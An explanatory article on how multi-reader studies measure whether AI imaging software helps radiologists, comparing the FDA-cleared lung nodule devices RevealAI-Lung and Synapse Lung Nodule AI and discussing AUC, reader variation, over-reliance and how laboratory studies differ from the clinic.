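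The radiologists waited 28 days between the two readings to make them less likely to remember their first answer. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guide for makers of software that detects abnormalities in images, recommends a gap of at least four weeks. If readers always used the device second, practice alone could make it look helpful. A maker can avoid this by having readers start with the device for half of the cases and without it for the other half. In *OncoVision* (2025), a study of AI for breast cancer, readers reassessed the same cases with AI, with no required gap between readings. The paper acknowledges that learning and recall could have affected the results.

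In a sequential design, the reader answers, sees the output immediately and answers again. FDA warns that this gives readers extra time on each case, and that they may hold back in their first answer because they know help is coming. But the design records what a reader thought just before seeing the output, which makes overrides easy to identify. When the readings are 28 days apart, a radiologist who first calls a nodule benign and later, with the software, calls it malignant may have followed the software or changed her mind independently. *Three-way Mixed Effect ANOVA to Estimate MRMC Limits of Agreement* (2021) explains that measuring this inconsistency requires each reader to read the cases twice under the same condition, which RevealDx's readers did not do.

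The researchers then compare the answers with a reference diagnosis, which may come from a biopsy, later scans or a panel of experts. The FDA recommends that nobody on the panel also serve as a reader.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the area under the curve

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom the reader identifies, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the reader clears. A radiologist who calls more nodules malignant will usually have higher sensitivity and lower specificity. RevealDx calculated both with a cutoff of 5 percent likelihood of cancer. With the software, average sensitivity rose from 68 to 82 percent and specificity from 34 to 47 percent. In a set of 54 malignant and 54 benign nodules, readers would find about 44 cancers instead of 37 and raise about 29 false alarms instead of 35.

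The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, summarises accuracy across all cutoffs. It equals the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen malignant nodule higher than a randomly chosen benign one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. RevealDx's readers averaged 0.538 without the software and 0.719 with it. The study's 54 malignant and 54 benign nodules form 2,916 malignant-benign pairs, so the average reader ranked about 530 more pairs correctly with the software.

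AUC can rise without changing any decision. If a radiologist rates a malignant and a benign nodule at 60 each, and the software moves the malignant one to 70, her AUC improves even though she would have ordered a biopsy for both anyway. For detection software, FDA therefore recommends that makers also report sensitivity and specificity, based on readers' explicit decisions rather than on a cutoff applied to their ratings. (RevealAI-Lung falls outside that guidance because it assesses nodules that someone has already found.)

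### Treating readers as a sample

A hospital that buys the software wants results that apply to its own radiologists, not only to the ten in the study. Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* that a result can extend to other clinicians and patients only if the readers and cases both represent the populations they come from and the analysis allows for variation in both. Analysts allow for variation among readers by treating them as a random sample of all possible readers. If they treat the readers as fixed, the result applies to new patients only when the same ten people read their images. In *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for studies meant to generalise to other readers.

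Three kinds of variation make the average gain uncertain. Readers differ in how much the device helps them, and cases differ in how much it helps with them. There is also an interaction, because a device may help one reader with faint nodules and another with nodules near the heart. If *J* readers each read *K* cases, the variance of the average gain is approximately

*V*<sub>readers</sub> / *J* + *V*<sub>cases</sub> / *K* + *V*<sub>interaction</sub> / (*J* × *K*).

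In a fully crossed study without repeat readings, the last term also includes each reader's own inconsistency. Here is an invented study with 15 readers and 300 cases.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation | Divide its square by | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 0.03 | 15 | 0.000060 |
| Cases | 0.12 | 300 | 0.000048 |
| Interaction and inconsistency | 0.30 | 4,500 | 0.000020 |

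The total is 0.000128, and its square root, the standard error, is about 0.011. Doubling the number of cases would reduce the second and third contributions but not the first, so a study with very few readers remains uncertain however many scans they read.

AUC needs an extra step because a single case has no AUC. RevealDx used a method that recalculates each reader's AUC with one case left out at a time. From the change, it assigns every case a value,

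*K* × (AUC with all cases) − (*K* − 1) × (AUC without that case),

and analysts can then separate the variation in these values into readers, cases and their interaction.

The mathematics assumes a random sample of readers, but companies recruit those who are willing to take part. FDA warns that a few readers with similar training, such as colleagues from one clinic, may not represent everyone who will use the device.

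### How an average gain can hide harm

Suppose the true average gain in AUC is 0.03, and gains vary between readers with a standard deviation of 0.03. Zero gain is then one standard deviation below the average, so if gains follow a normal distribution, about 16 percent of readers become less accurate with the device. Among 1,000 radiologists, about 159 would be worse off, and 23 of them would lose more than 0.03.

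The device could still pass a test of average benefit. With the invented study's standard error of 0.011, an observed gain of 0.03 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.008 to 0.052, which excludes zero. Quadrupling the number of readers and cases would halve the standard error and make a pass almost certain, but the same 16 percent of readers would still be worse off.

The share of readers left worse off depends on how much the gain varies between readers. With the same average gain, a standard deviation of 0.015 would leave about 2 percent of readers worse off, and one of 0.06 would leave 31 percent. A hospital cannot tell which of these situations it faces from a published average and its confidence interval.

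### Two lung devices

In May 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared another lung device, Fujifilm's Synapse Lung Nodule AI, which draws boxes around possible nodules on screening scans. Neither company's summary reports how often radiologists accepted wrong outputs, and only RevealDx's gives results for individual readers.

| | RevealAI-Lung | Synapse Lung Nodule AI |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge how likely a nodule is to be cancer | Find nodules |
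| Readers | 10 radiologists of varied experience | 15 thoracic radiologists |
| Cases | 108, half malignant | 300 scans, 100 with nodules |
| Average AUC without the device | 0.538 | 0.768 |
| Average AUC with the device | 0.719 | 0.835 |
| Individual readers' results | All ten | None |

All ten of RevealDx's readers improved, by between 0.106 and 0.258. This result is still consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with as many as 26 percent of all radiologists not improving. However, the gains in the published table average 0.181 with a standard deviation of 0.055, which puts the average more than three standard deviations above zero. If gains are normally distributed, the upper limit on the share of radiologists who would not improve on these cases falls to about 3 percent. Ten readers are too few to check that assumption, particularly for the unusual readers who matter most here.

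The table also shows that the radiologists who did worst alone gained most from the software, with a correlation of −0.91 between AUC without it and the gain. Regression to the mean probably explains part of this, because one radiologist's AUC on 108 cases has a standard error of roughly 0.05. The radiologists' AUCs also became more alike, ranging from 0.437 to 0.639 without the software and from 0.682 to 0.773 with it, as one would expect if they were all moving towards the same score.

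The radiologists may have been right to override the software. RevealDx's summary gives no AUC for the software alone on the 108 cases in the reader study, so a hospital cannot tell whether the overrides improved on the software's score or made the result worse. It would need to know this before adopting a deference rule. In tests on three other groups of patients, the software alone had an AUC above 0.8, higher than any of the ten radiologists achieved with its help, but those cases were not matched for size and may have been easier.

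The figures in Fujifilm's summary are consistent with a wider range of differences between readers. The summary reports an average gain of 0.067 across 15 readers, with a p-value below 0.001. Individual gains could still have a standard deviation of about 0.06, provided that nearly all the uncertainty came from differences between readers. In that case, about 14 percent of radiologists would be less accurate with the device. The published figures are equally consistent with almost no radiologists being less accurate with it.

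Fujifilm also concludes that the device improves radiologists' sensitivity, but the summary gives no figures for their sensitivity with or without the device. All 15 readers specialised in chest imaging, whereas FDA cleared the device to help "the radiologist" with screening scans. A general radiologist might gain more from the device, having more room to improve, or might be worse at recognising a false mark.

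Imaging studies have long tended to leave out results for individual readers. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* (Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 51 imaging studies, half of which had six readers or fewer. Of the 30 that published accuracy curves, only six showed one for each reader. The average change in AUC was 0.05, so if readers differed as much as in the 16 percent example, some could easily have done worse.

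### How the laboratory differs from the clinic

Disease is usually far more common in reader studies than in a clinic. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study in Singapore, had 17 radiologists read 500 cases, half of which were cancers. Researchers would need about 50,000 women to find 250 cancers in a screening programme where 5 women in 1,000 have the disease.

Changing only the share of patients with disease does not, in principle, alter sensitivity, specificity or AUC, but it greatly alters how often an alert is right. Suppose an AI system has 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity. If half of the patients in a study have cancer, 90 percent of its alerts are correct. If 5 in 1,000 women at screening have cancer, the system flags 4 or 5 women with cancer and about 100 without for every 1,000 screened, so only about 4 percent of its alerts are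 correct. A radiologist who learned to trust alerts in the study would be badly prepared for screening. More than 99.9 percent of unflagged screening scans would be free of cancer, which gives radiologists far more reason to stop looking closely at them than they had in the study. FDA acknowledges that readers may change their behaviour if they realise that a study contains an unusual amount of disease.

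The choice of cases can also change the size of the benefit. RevealDx matched its malignant and benign nodules for size, which removed one of the radiologists' main clues. Without the software, three of the ten radiologists did worse than guessing. In the study of the older device to which RevealDx compared its own, doctors' AUC rose from 0.819 to 0.888. The older device's smaller gain does not show that it is worse, because its readers had much less room to improve.

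Readers in a study also know that their answers will not affect anyone's treatment. They may take less care than usual, or more because someone is checking. They don't have a queue of urgent patients or a colleague on the phone. Fujifilm's readers spent 0.76 minutes less on each case with the device. They may have saved some of that time by searching unmarked parts of the lung less thoroughly, but the summary doesn't include enough detail to check.

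Petrick and colleagues note that readers often see only the images and the device's output, while doctors usually also have the patient's history and other test results. Withholding this information makes the device's effect easier to isolate, but it also removes one of the best reasons to override the device, since such information helped radiologists in the CheXpert experiment. RevealDx's radiologists had only the scan and the score when using the software, so the study could not measure how well they would use other information.

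### Errors that nobody counted

A very accurate device gives researchers few chances to observe over-reliance. If it is wrong in 5 of 100 cases, each reader sees only five errors. A company could add more cases that the device gets wrong, but FDA advises against choosing cases according to the device's performance. The advice stops companies from selecting cases that make their product look better. It also discourages the easiest way to measure how readers respond to errors, although a company could test such cases separately and exclude them from the main accuracy figures.

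Fujifilm's device alone found 78.3 percent of nodules and made an average of 0.76 false marks per scan. Across 300 scans, it would have made about 228 false marks, which each of the 15 radiologists would have had to reject, and missed more than 20 nodules. Fujifilm could therefore have determined, without a separate test, which radiologists accepted the most false marks and which overlooked the most unmarked nodules, but its summary reports neither.

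A net gain can hide such errors, just as overall accuracy can. A radiologist who finds five more nodules with a device than without it may have found eight extra but missed three she would have found alone, because the device did not mark them. She might miss more if the device became less accurate.

### What evidence from the clinic adds

The FDA accepts field tests, which evaluate a device in clinical use, but says they may be impractical when a disease is rare. Petrick and colleagues report that makers of AI for colonoscopy have used prospective studies with two groups. These studies include the effects of real patients and workloads, but each doctor sees different patients, which makes doctors harder to compare. In the 2026 Norwegian trial described earlier, one endoscopist's final score was based on only 14 examinations.

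Routine records can cover much longer periods than reader studies. In the 2026 study of software that detects blood clots in the lungs, radiologists still differed after five years of use. A reader study lasting a few weeks cannot show whether such differences persist, or whether people check less as they get used to a device. RevealDx's readers had practised on just 18 cases. But RevealDx could compare each radiologist's ratings of the same nodules with and without the software, which routine records rarely allow.

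Even years of clinical records may reveal little about how one person handles an AI's rare errors. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, 25 of them from women with cancer, and the AI misses 10 percent of cancers. She would see two or three cancers a year that the AI missed. That is about 25 in a decade, too few to distinguish reliably between someone who catches half of them and someone who catches two thirds. A reader study could include 25 such cases in one afternoon. Hospitals need both kinds of evidence, because reader studies can include enough errors, and clinical records show whether people behave the same way when they are busy and no longer feel observed.

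### Supporting a claim about nearly every reader

A maker would have to report how a device's effects vary between radiologists, not just the average, to claim that it helps nearly all of them. A table of individual results like RevealDx's is a good start, but it needs a confidence interval for each reader. Suppose a device truly improves everyone's AUC by 0.03, and chance adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. About 16 percent of readers would still appear to get worse. The maker should therefore estimate how much of the variation is real. Having some readers repeat cases under the same condition would help show how often they change their minds without new advice.

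For each reader, the maker should also report four figures:

- how many wrong outputs the reader faced;
- how many of them the reader accepted;
- how many correct outputs the reader faced;
- how many of those the reader rejected.

The second and fourth figures measure over-reliance and under-reliance directly. For a detection device, the maker should separate false marks from abnormalities the device missed, because a radiologist who is good at dismissing false marks may still stop searching unmarked areas.

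Finally, the maker should set a limit in advance on the share of readers the device may harm. It might claim that no more than 5 percent of intended users lose over 0.01 in AUC. If it could measure each reader's true effect exactly, supporting that claim at 95 percent confidence would take 59 readers if none were harmed beyond that margin, and 93 if one was. The two lung studies had 10 and 15 readers. Fewer readers would be enough if the maker could justify assuming that effects are normally distributed across readers, but the claim would then depend on that assumption being accurate for the readers harmed most.

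A fully crossed study with 59 readers and 300 cases would require 35,400 readings, about four times as many as Fujifilm's. Companies have little regulatory reason to pay for that. FDA requires proof that some image-analysis devices improve readers' performance, but it does not limit the share of readers who may get worse. Publishing individual results for the readers a company has already studied would cost much less. FDA's guidance on detection software recommends that makers electronically submit the data behind their statistical analyses, so the agency may have enough information to produce a table of individual results for some devices.
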